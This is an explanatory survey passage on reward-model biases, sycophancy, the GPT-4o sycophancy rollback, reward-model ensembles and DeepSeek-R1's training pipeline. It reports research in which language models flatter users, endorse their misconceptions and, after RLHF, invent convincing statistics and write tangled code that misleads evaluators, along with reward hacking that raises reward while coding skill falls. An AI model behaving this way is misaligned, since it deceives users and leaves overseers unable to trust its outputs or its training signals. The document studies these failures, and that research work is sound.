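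These were small models trained on the public data of 2023, and developers have since worked on the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on correct and incorrect answers of different lengths. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalized length instead and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correction that treats every preference for length as an error creates new mistakes. The paper also argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization towards those that remain.

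Reward models have many other biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists preferences for many paragraphs, bold type and exclamation marks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds a preference for vague answers that touch on many aspects of a question without saying anything specific, and suggests that the preference for lists and headings comes from how often they appear in the answers annotators chose. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test for such biases drawn from real users' choices between chatbot answers. In each pair, the answer the user rejected is at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and at least as heavily formatted.

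### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

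To see whether preference data encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe the answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias in the data was mild, as it was for length.

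Optimization did not always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. Sycophancy was already present when that training began, so earlier stages must also have contributed. A reward model's score depends on agreement and many other features, and the net effect of optimization depends on which of these the policy can most easily change.

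In another experiment, the team generated persuasive answers that endorsed the user's error for 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred these to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these percentages measure what an extensive search can find and are a poor guide to ordinary answers. Crowd workers who compared the same kinds of answers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

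Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 open models at different stages of training, from the base model through SFT and preference training to release. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every model that had received further training. Since these included models measured after SFT but before preference training, learned rewards are unlikely to be the only cause. When the user suggested a different answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, note that researchers seldom ask whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic, a warning that applies to much of this work.

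### When the raters themselves are misled

A reader can spot padding, and a developer who notices it can reject the policy. Errors that people cannot see are worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such errors. They used two tasks with known answers so that they could compare human judgements with the truth.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO on two different reward models, one learned from people's evaluations of such arguments and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The second task was to write programs that solve competition problems. The team had too few human evaluations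 of these programs to train a reward model, so it used a rule that imitated evaluators' habits. In a pilot study, people had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. It counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, including teachers and editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

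| Reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval of the outputs rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

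Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

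In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The percentages may not carry over to other settings because the models were small by present standards and the time limits were short, though few people who rate chatbot answers spend even three minutes on each.

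These results bear on a hope behind much work on reward models, that a more accurate one would solve the problem. Suppose a reward model predicted perfectly how likely a rater is to approve any answer. Let $c$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. The average reward is then

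$$c\,t+(1-c)\,f.$$

The policy can raise average approval by being right more often or by making its mistakes more convincing. For example, suppose half the answers are correct and raters approve 80% of those. If $f$, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, rises from 41% to 65%, as it did with the task-specific reward, average approval rises from 60.5% to 72.5%. To gain as much through accuracy alone, the policy would have to raise its share of correct answers from 50% to 81%. On a hard task, a more persuasive style may be much easier to learn than that much extra accuracy.

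The programming experiment came fairly close to this situation. The two-test reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, and evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the reward predicted a person's verdict nearly as well as a second person would have. Even if a better reward model closed that small gap, the policy would still earn reward for misleading people.

### GPT-4o in April and May 2025

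A similar problem reached the public through ChatGPT. On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

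OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, added that besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

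According to the second account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

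It is plausible, but only a suspicion, that the added signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI established that it had added the signal and that the updated model was more sycophantic. It did not publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the signal, which would be needed to show how much the signal contributed. It also did not give the weights of the different rewards. OpenAI was even more cautious about memory, saying it had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

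OpenAI is more definite about what its tests missed. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but no evaluation required before release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Its user trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures overlap with the signal that the update had added to training, so they were poorly suited to finding the update's flaws.

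OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, even when the numerical results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. Its first account had announced that the reward would change to give more weight to long-term satisfaction in feedback. That might reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it would do less to reduce errors they never discover.

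### Reward model ensembles

One technical defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If a policy finds an answer that one model overrates, the others may score it correctly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

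$$\bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2.$$

Suppose five reward models score a worthless answer whose correct score is 0. If one gives it 5 and the others give it 0, the mean is 1, the minimum is 0, and the penalized score with $\lambda=0.5$ is −1. Averaging reduces the error, while the minimum and the penalized score remove any incentive to write the answer. But if all five give it 5, there is no disagreement, and every method returns 5.

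The same limit appears in the arithmetic of averages. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With five models and no correlation, this is 20% of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%.

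Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' synthetic method, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined if they ranked answers by the lowest proxy score or penalized disagreement between the proxies. It declined when they used the mean score and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

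*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. The Google team used human preference data and varied the reward models more thoroughly. For each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, then turned each one into five reward models for every task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. Their scores diverged further as a policy was optimized against one of them.

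Ensembles benefit from such disagreement, and models with different pretraining made better ensembles than models that differed only in their later training. On the Reddit summaries, selection with an ensemble of the largest models, each pretrained differently, produced a 90% win rate against the SFT model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' faults. A separate language model that was not trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

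Policies exploited even the most diverse ensembles of reward models, because every member rewarded the same changes in their outputs. In a policy trained to be a helpful assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a checker finds less to fault in a summary that makes fewer claims.

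In the preference data, about 8% of the preferred answers were lists, and so were about 8% of the rejected ones, so the reward models did not learn to favour lists from an obvious difference between the two groups. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute errors shared across an ensemble to the way neural networks extrapolate. Ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well for borderline cases similar to their training data. Far from those data, their members can all make the same error, and optimization moves the policy toward it.

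The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The label noise that Coste and colleagues added was random, so each reward model could respond to it differently, and averaging the models' scores or using them cautiously could remove much of the effect. Human preferences also contain consistent biases, which every model trained on them can learn. Later work has mainly reduced the computing that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single network three scoring layers and found that it performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other ways to save computing, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. However, sharing a network removes the differences in pretraining that helped most in the Google experiments.

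Pretraining the reward models differently would not help much against errors that come from the raters. If invented statistics convince people, five reward models trained on their judgements will probably all score them highly. Because the scores would then agree, neither taking the minimum score nor penalising disagreement would correct the error.

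## 2025: how DeepSeek-R1 made supervised data for tasks without a checkable answer

Length corrections and ensembles are meant to make a learned reward safer to optimize. DeepSeek relied more on imitation for writing, role-play and open questions. It trained R1 on roughly 200,000 example answers to such requests and used learned rewards only in a short final stage.

DeepSeek described this process twice. *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025. On 17 September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with a long supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The January version gave the order of the training stages and the approximate amounts of data, but it mentioned human annotators only in connection with a small first set of examples. The later version added test scores for three intermediate models, counts of prompts and samples by subject,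 a few complete samples and a fuller account of the annotators' work.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an analysis from April, described the data for R1's first reinforcement learning stage as unknown. The Nature supplement reports 26,000 reasoning prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek clarified the kinds of data it had used in response to reviewers' comments. It did not publish the data, so outsiders can check only the few examples it printed.

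### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek built all of these models on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text but not to answer requests. For R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning to this network without training it on any example answers. The 10,400 steps made R1-Zero good at mathematics, but it remained poor at writing and open questions.

R1-Zero's rule-based rewards did not favour clear prose, a suitable tone or an explanation a reader could follow, and its training prompts included no requests for poems or advice. Its reasoning often mixed Chinese and English, the two main languages of the base model's training text. After the reasoning, it gave only the final answer, without the explanation a user would expect. This failure differs from reward hacking because the rewards measured correctness well and R1-Zero did become more correct.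 However, they covered only a small part of what people want from an assistant.

DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages. The first three stages produced models called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Starting point | Method | Data or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT | Thousands of rewritten reasoning examples |
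| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT | About 800,000 samples, reasoning and general |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards, with learned rewards in the final 400 steps |

The examples for Dev1 came from R1-Zero. It wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek also had DeepSeek-V3, the general assistant it released in December 2024, turn each bare answer into a short worked solution. It instructed V3 not to add any step that was missing from the original reasoning.

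R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek made R1 write "I" more often because it believed that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, though it acknowledged that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should. A developer can thus give a model a doubtful preference through the examples it imitates, even without a reward model.

DeepSeek trained Dev2 by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problem as R1-Zero, but added the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language to the reward for a correct answer. A program can measure this part of readability, although readability as a whole has no reliable check. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, the extra reward kept the language consistent, left the mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score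 because people prefer text in one language.

DeepSeek trained Dev3 from the base model instead of continuing from Dev2, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* points out. Dev3 could therefore learn from Dev2 only through the solutions Dev2 wrote for the new dataset. Dev3 was also the first stage of R1's training to include writing, role-play and general questions.

### The 800,000 samples

The supplement to the Nature version breaks the dataset down by subject.

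| Subject | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

DeepSeek's text gives rounder figures of about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. The second group included software engineering data such as program repair and web page design, which may fall under code in the table. That would explain why the table's general row has fewer than 200,000 samples. General samples make up 22% of the dataset but only about 6% of its tokens, because they are much shorter than the mathematics and code solutions.

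To make the reasoning samples, DeepSeek had Dev2 write several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained code blocks or long paragraphs. Where a rule could not decide whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek-V3 acted as a judge model. Given the question, a reference answer and Dev2's answer, it wrote an analysis and then marked Dev2's answer correct or incorrect.

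A learned judge had therefore already helped select the supervised data, but it was under much less pressure than a reward model in reinforcement learning. Keeping only the share $a$ of a model's answers that the judge accepts produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is $\ln(1/a)$. If one answer in four passes, the divergence is 1.4, about the same as from choosing the best of ten. Some wrong answers will get through, but Dev2 did not then learn from the verdicts which kinds the judge accepts.

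The general samples usually had no reference answer. DeepSeek reused parts of the supervised data it had made for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the responses for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and annotators verified their accuracy. The V3 supervised dataset had 1.5 million samples, and DeepSeek does not say which it reused.

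R1 was also meant to think before it answered, so for some general prompts DeepSeek had V3 write out its reasoning first. DeepSeek asked for short, conversational paragraphs that began with the user's situation, including any unstated needs. Prompts such as "hello" got no reasoning. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek reports, without giving figures, that this artificial reasoning helped the model notice format requirements and work out what users meant.

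### One sample in full

The request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along" is one of these general samples. The response begins with eight short paragraphs of reasoning. They restate the request, note that the required ending suggests a surprise, and raise the ideas of an underwater setting and a search for treasure. They then outline a poem in four-line stanzas with a simple rhyme scheme, including what each stanza should do.

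The poem follows the plan. The first stanza has shadows, a sunken chest and a sailor's song. In the second, divers look for pearls and gold, and the last line reveals what they found: "It wasn't treasure... it was tentacles all along." The lines rhyme in pairs.

SFT raises the probability of every token in the response, including the reasoning. The reasoning is about five times as long as the poem, so the policy mostly learns how to plan a poem from this sample. The planning can carry over to other requests more easily than the particular rhymes can.

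The sample also shows how little an accuracy check can do for creative writing. An annotator can confirm that the poem is short, rhymes and ends as requested. But its closing words, "all along", also end the first stanza, and editors might disagree about whether to cut the earlier use. The repetition doesn't make the poem inaccurate, and DeepSeek does not explain what accuracy meant for this kind of text.

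### What people did

In the conclusion of the Nature version, DeepSeek writes that, for tasks without a reliable reward signal, R1 "uses human annotation to create supervised data". The detailed accounts do not describe people writing the example poems and pieces of advice, although a reader could take the phrase to mean that.

People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning for the first set of examples, a small dataset for Dev1, and checked the versions that a language model produced in the same style. They also verified V2.5's answers for the V3 dataset and, later, the outputs that came with V3's artificial reasoning. The rewritten reasoning is the only text that DeepSeek describes people composing, and for writing and role-play it describes them only checking outputs.

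"Annotation" can cover this kind of work, but the phrase makes the human share sound larger than the record supports. The published costs also suggest that machines wrote much of the text. DeepSeek put the creation of its supervised data at 5,000 hours of GPU time, worth $10,000 at its assumed rental price, though that sum leaves out the annotators' wages.

The difference matters because people who write an answer are limited by their own skill and patience, while people who check a fluent answer may accept errors they would never have made themselves. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers even before it was trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's annotators may have done much better if they had easier questions or more time. DeepSeek does not report how many answers they rejected or corrected, which would be the most useful single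 figure for judging the quality of this data.

### The change from Dev2 to Dev3

DeepSeek tested its intermediate models on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard. In both, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval adjusts its score for answer length. DeepSeek gave GPT-4 Turbo only the text after the reasoning, so that long reasoning could not raise the score. The older models' scores come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

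| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Dev2 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 50.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 85.5 |

Dev3 gained 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 2.4 on ArenaHard. The larger gain on AlpacaEval is to be expected, because DeepSeek regards it as a test of writing and straightforward questions, while ArenaHard has many complex prompts, including coding and debugging. GPT-4 Turbo probably has some of the biases described earlier, but Dev3's training did not use its verdicts as a reward, so the policy could not directly learn to exploit those biases.

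It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the general samples, because between Dev2 and Dev3 DeepSeek also went back to the base model, added several hundred thousand reasoning samples and brought in software engineering data. A fair test would train two models on the same reasoning samples, one with the general samples and one without. Some other published scores dropped from Dev2 to Dev3, so the new dataset was not an improvement in every respect.

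After this round of imitation, Dev3 still did worse on both benchmarks than V3, the assistant DeepSeek already had. The two share a base model and part of their supervised data, but V3 had a larger set of examples and had also gone through reinforcement learning with a learned reward. Either difference, or both, could explain the gap.

### What imitation avoids, and what it costs

SFT gives the policy no score to raise by finding an unusual answer. Leave aside the division by length in the SFT formula, and write $D$ for the distribution of example answers to a prompt. The average loss is then

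$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(D)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of the examples, measures how varied they are and does not depend on the policy. The second term is zero when the policy matches the examples and positive otherwise. Training longer can therefore bring the policy closer to the examples, but it cannot move the policy past them towards answers that a flawed judge would score even higher. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, any answer that the reward model overrates tends to become more likely than it should be.

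Long SFT can still cause ordinary overfitting, but a developer can detect it by testing the model on examples held back from training. DeepSeek made only two or three passes over its 800,000 samples.

A developer can also inspect the supervised examples behind a bad habit. If the model starts every poem with "Beneath the waves", the developer can search the examples for the phrase and remove some that contain it. By contrast, a reward model's preference for a phrase is spread over billions of parameters, and the developer may learn of it only after the policy has exploited it.

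The first drawback, which follows from the same equation, is that nothing in the loss rewards an answer for being better than the example. A policy that matched the examples perfectly would write answers of the same average quality, by any measure. This is not a strict limit, because real models match the examples imperfectly and must also handle new prompts. Dev3 beat V2.5 on AlpacaEval by 11.6 points, although V2.5 had probably written many of the answers Dev3 learned from. A stronger base model and the habit of thinking before answering could both have helped.

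For reasoning, DeepSeek could raise this ceiling by selecting. If Dev2 solved a problem in only a quarter of its attempts, an exact check still produced examples that were all correct. A weaker check helps less. Suppose a share $c$ of the answers is correct, and the checker accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers among those it keeps is

$$\frac{c\,t}{c\,t+(1-c)\,f}.$$

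If half the answers are correct, $t$ is 80% and $f$ is the 41% that Wen and colleagues measured, selection raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 66%. An accuracy check may filter poems very little. It removes poems that miss the required ending but keeps dull ones, so the remaining examples are about as good as V2.5's usual acceptable work.

The second drawback is errors in the examples. According to the supplement to the Nature version, these can spread into the model's behaviour. If V2.5 tended to invent a certain kind of detail and annotators missed it, R1 would learn to do the same.

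A model trained on another model's text can copy habits that the other model learned from a reward model. V3's reinforcement learning had covered writing and role-play, with a reward model scoring creative work. When V3 then wrote reasoning for R1's general samples, it may have included some of the habits it had learned this way. R1 did not optimize that reward model during SFT, so it could not push those habits further, but it could still copy any that were already in the text.

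The data also had gaps. Almost every sample was a single request and a single reply, which DeepSeek says may limit R1 in longer conversations. In January 2025 it listed multi-turn conversations and complex role-play among the tasks on which the finished R1 still did worse than V3. More examples could fill such gaps, but making R1 write better than its examples required judging which answers were better. For most of these tasks, DeepSeek could do that at scale only with a learned reward.

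## 2025: the 400 steps of preference training in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built two reward models for the last stage of R1's training, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used them for only 400 training steps.

### Two reward models

The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs. The requests did not call for reasoning and came from public datasets or from users who had agreed to share their data. DeepSeek-V3 judged which of the two answers in each pair was better. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes the instructions, which follow the format of the ArenaHard benchmark. V3 had to write its own answer, compare the two candidates with it and correct any mistakes. It then assessed whether each was helpful, relevant and concise, and, where the request called for it, creative. Finally, it rated one answer slightly or significantly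 better, or declared a tie.

Judge models may favour whichever answer comes first, so DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order each time, and averaged the results. If the four draws were independent, each order came up exactly twice for only about 6 pairs in 16. Individual labels could therefore still contain some position bias, but it should roughly cancel out over the whole dataset.

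DeepSeek kept a pair only if the average difference exceeded 1, but it does not explain how it turned verdicts into numbers. If "significantly better" counts as 2 and "slightly better" as 1, four verdicts of "slightly better" would average exactly 1, and the pair would be dropped. This filter removes doubtful labels but also close comparisons. The reward model therefore trained mostly on clear differences, but during reinforcement learning it had to rank sixteen answers from the same policy, many of them probably close in quality.

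DeepSeek also made sure that chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset. This removes an overall preference for length, though longer answers could still have been chosen more often for requests for advice and shorter ones for factual questions. DeepSeek trained the reward model on texts of up to 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when using it to give rewards, so the scores for very long answers rested on extrapolation.

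DeepSeek says it aimed to capture human preferences, but it describes no human labels for helpfulness. So at best, this reward model predicted V3's judgments. V3 wrote its own answer before judging, so it may have favoured answers like its own and marked down correct ones that contradicted its mistakes.

For the safety model, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with model-written answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under a set of guidelines. It does not say who or what applied the labels. The model learned from single answers instead of pairs. DeepSeek does not print the loss, but the usual one for a score $r$ is

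$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(r) & \text{if the answer is safe}\\ -\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big) & \text{if it is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

This loss gives the score a fixed meaning, which a score learned from pairs lacks. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that the answer is safe, and a score of 4 to about 98%. GRPO discards that information when it subtracts the group mean. If all sixteen answers to a prompt are clearly safe, the algorithm still pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring ones, which could encourage needless caution.

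The helpfulness model scored only the final text, so that its scores would interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the final text.

### The combined reward and the schedule

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for the final stage as a plain sum:

$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{language}},\qquad R_{\text{general}}=R_{\text{reward model}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

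Reasoning problems received the rule-based rewards. General prompts came from either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and that dataset's reward model scored the answers. The language term from the earlier stage applied to both kinds of prompt.

For a request such as the tentacle poem, most of this sum has no effect. If all sixteen poems use the required tags and contain only English, their format and language terms are equal and cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only the reward model's scores then determine which poems the policy is trained to imitate. DeepSeek describes no rule for checking the poem's closing words at this stage, so even that requirement probably depended on the reward model's score.

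The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general prompts and the preference rewards only for the last 400. DeepSeek says it did this because more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. It does not explain how it chose 400, or what share of the prompts in those steps were still reasoning problems. That share matters because problems with rule-based rewards would have helped to preserve the policy's other skills.

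DeepSeek kept most settings from the earlier reinforcement learning stage. If those included the batch size, each step used 32 prompts with 16 answers each, and the 400 steps covered at most 12,800 prompts and about 205,000 answers. The supplement lists 66,000 general prompts for helpfulness and 12,000 for safety, so at that batch size the 400 steps used no more than a sixth of them. Each large batch of generated answers supplied 16 steps. On that schedule, there were only about 25 rounds of generating new answers and training on their scores.

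### A rising reward and a falling coding score

The supplement shows one chart as evidence of reward hacking, from a run that used the helpfulness model. Over about 700 steps, the average reward rose while the policy's success rate on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The chart's scale for the success rate runs from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most 8 percentage points. DeepSeek does not name the model it trained or say whether the run included coding problems with rule-based rewards.

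The chart shows that this reward could rise while a skill it did not measure declined, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

The chart does not measure the quality of writing, advice or role-play, the tasks that the reward model was meant to score, so the policy's stories might have been better at step 700 than at the start, or much worse. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model with a pairwise loss, under which a rise of one point in reward predicts that V3 would prefer the later answer about 73% of the time. The supplement does not report whether V3 did prefer the later answers, or whether people agreed.

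Ordinary forgetting could also explain the drop. A policy that trains mainly on conversation may lose some coding skill even if the reward measures good conversation perfectly, because no part of the reward maintains that skill. To distinguish forgetting from reward hacking, DeepSeek would have needed human comparisons of answers from different points in the run, or a second run with the same general prompts and some coding problems mixed in. DeepSeek calls the result reward hacking, and earlier research makes that plausible, but one run with one outside measure cannot establish it.

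The chart does not show R1's own run either. R1's Codeforces rating rose during its final stage, from 1,746 for Dev3 to 2,029. It may have risen above 2,029 during the 1,300 rule-based steps and then fallen during the last 400. DeepSeek published no scores from step 1,300 that would show whether this happened.

### How a small preference becomes a large update

GRPO can turn even a slight bias in the reward model into a strong push. Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers to a request for advice. Three of them score 0.70. The fourth scores 0.74 because it uses bullet points, a format the reward model slightly favours. The mean is 0.71, and the standard deviation is

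$$\sqrt{\frac{3\times(-0.01)^2+0.03^2}{4}}\approx 0.0173.$$

The advantage of the fourth answer is therefore $0.03/0.0173$, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

Dividing by such a small standard deviation multiplies the differences by 58. The resulting advantages are the same as for a mathematics problem that the policy solves in one attempt out of four, so the update favours bullet points as strongly as it would favour the correct solution.

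In a group of sixteen, as in R1's training, a single favoured answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about +3.87, and the others get −0.26. More generally, if a share $p$ of the answers has the favoured format and they are otherwise equal, each of those answers gets

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The push on each answer is thus strongest while the format is still rare.

Random errors in the scores would do less damage. If the extra 0.04 went to a different kind of answer on every prompt, the pushes would mostly cancel. Ten thousand pushes of equal size in random directions typically add up to a net effect of about 100 pushes, while the same number in one direction add up to all 10,000. So a small, consistent preference for a format can shape the policy more than much larger errors that vary from prompt to prompt.

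The effect also depends on how much the answers' scores differ for other reasons. If real differences in quality gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.5, the bonus for bullet points would change an answer's advantage by only about 0.08. The bonus is dangerous when the reward model otherwise rates a prompt's answers almost equally. R1's final stage may have had many such prompts, because DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the generated text is, from 1 to 0.7. It did so because higher values made the text incoherent at this stage, but more uniform answers probably also have closer scores.

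### From Dev3 to R1

The finished R1 did far better than Dev3 on the two benchmarks of open-ended requests. The supplement also gives DeepSeek-V3's scores for comparison.

| Benchmark | How answers are scored | Dev3 | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo's preferences | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| ArenaHard | GPT-4 Turbo's preferences | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
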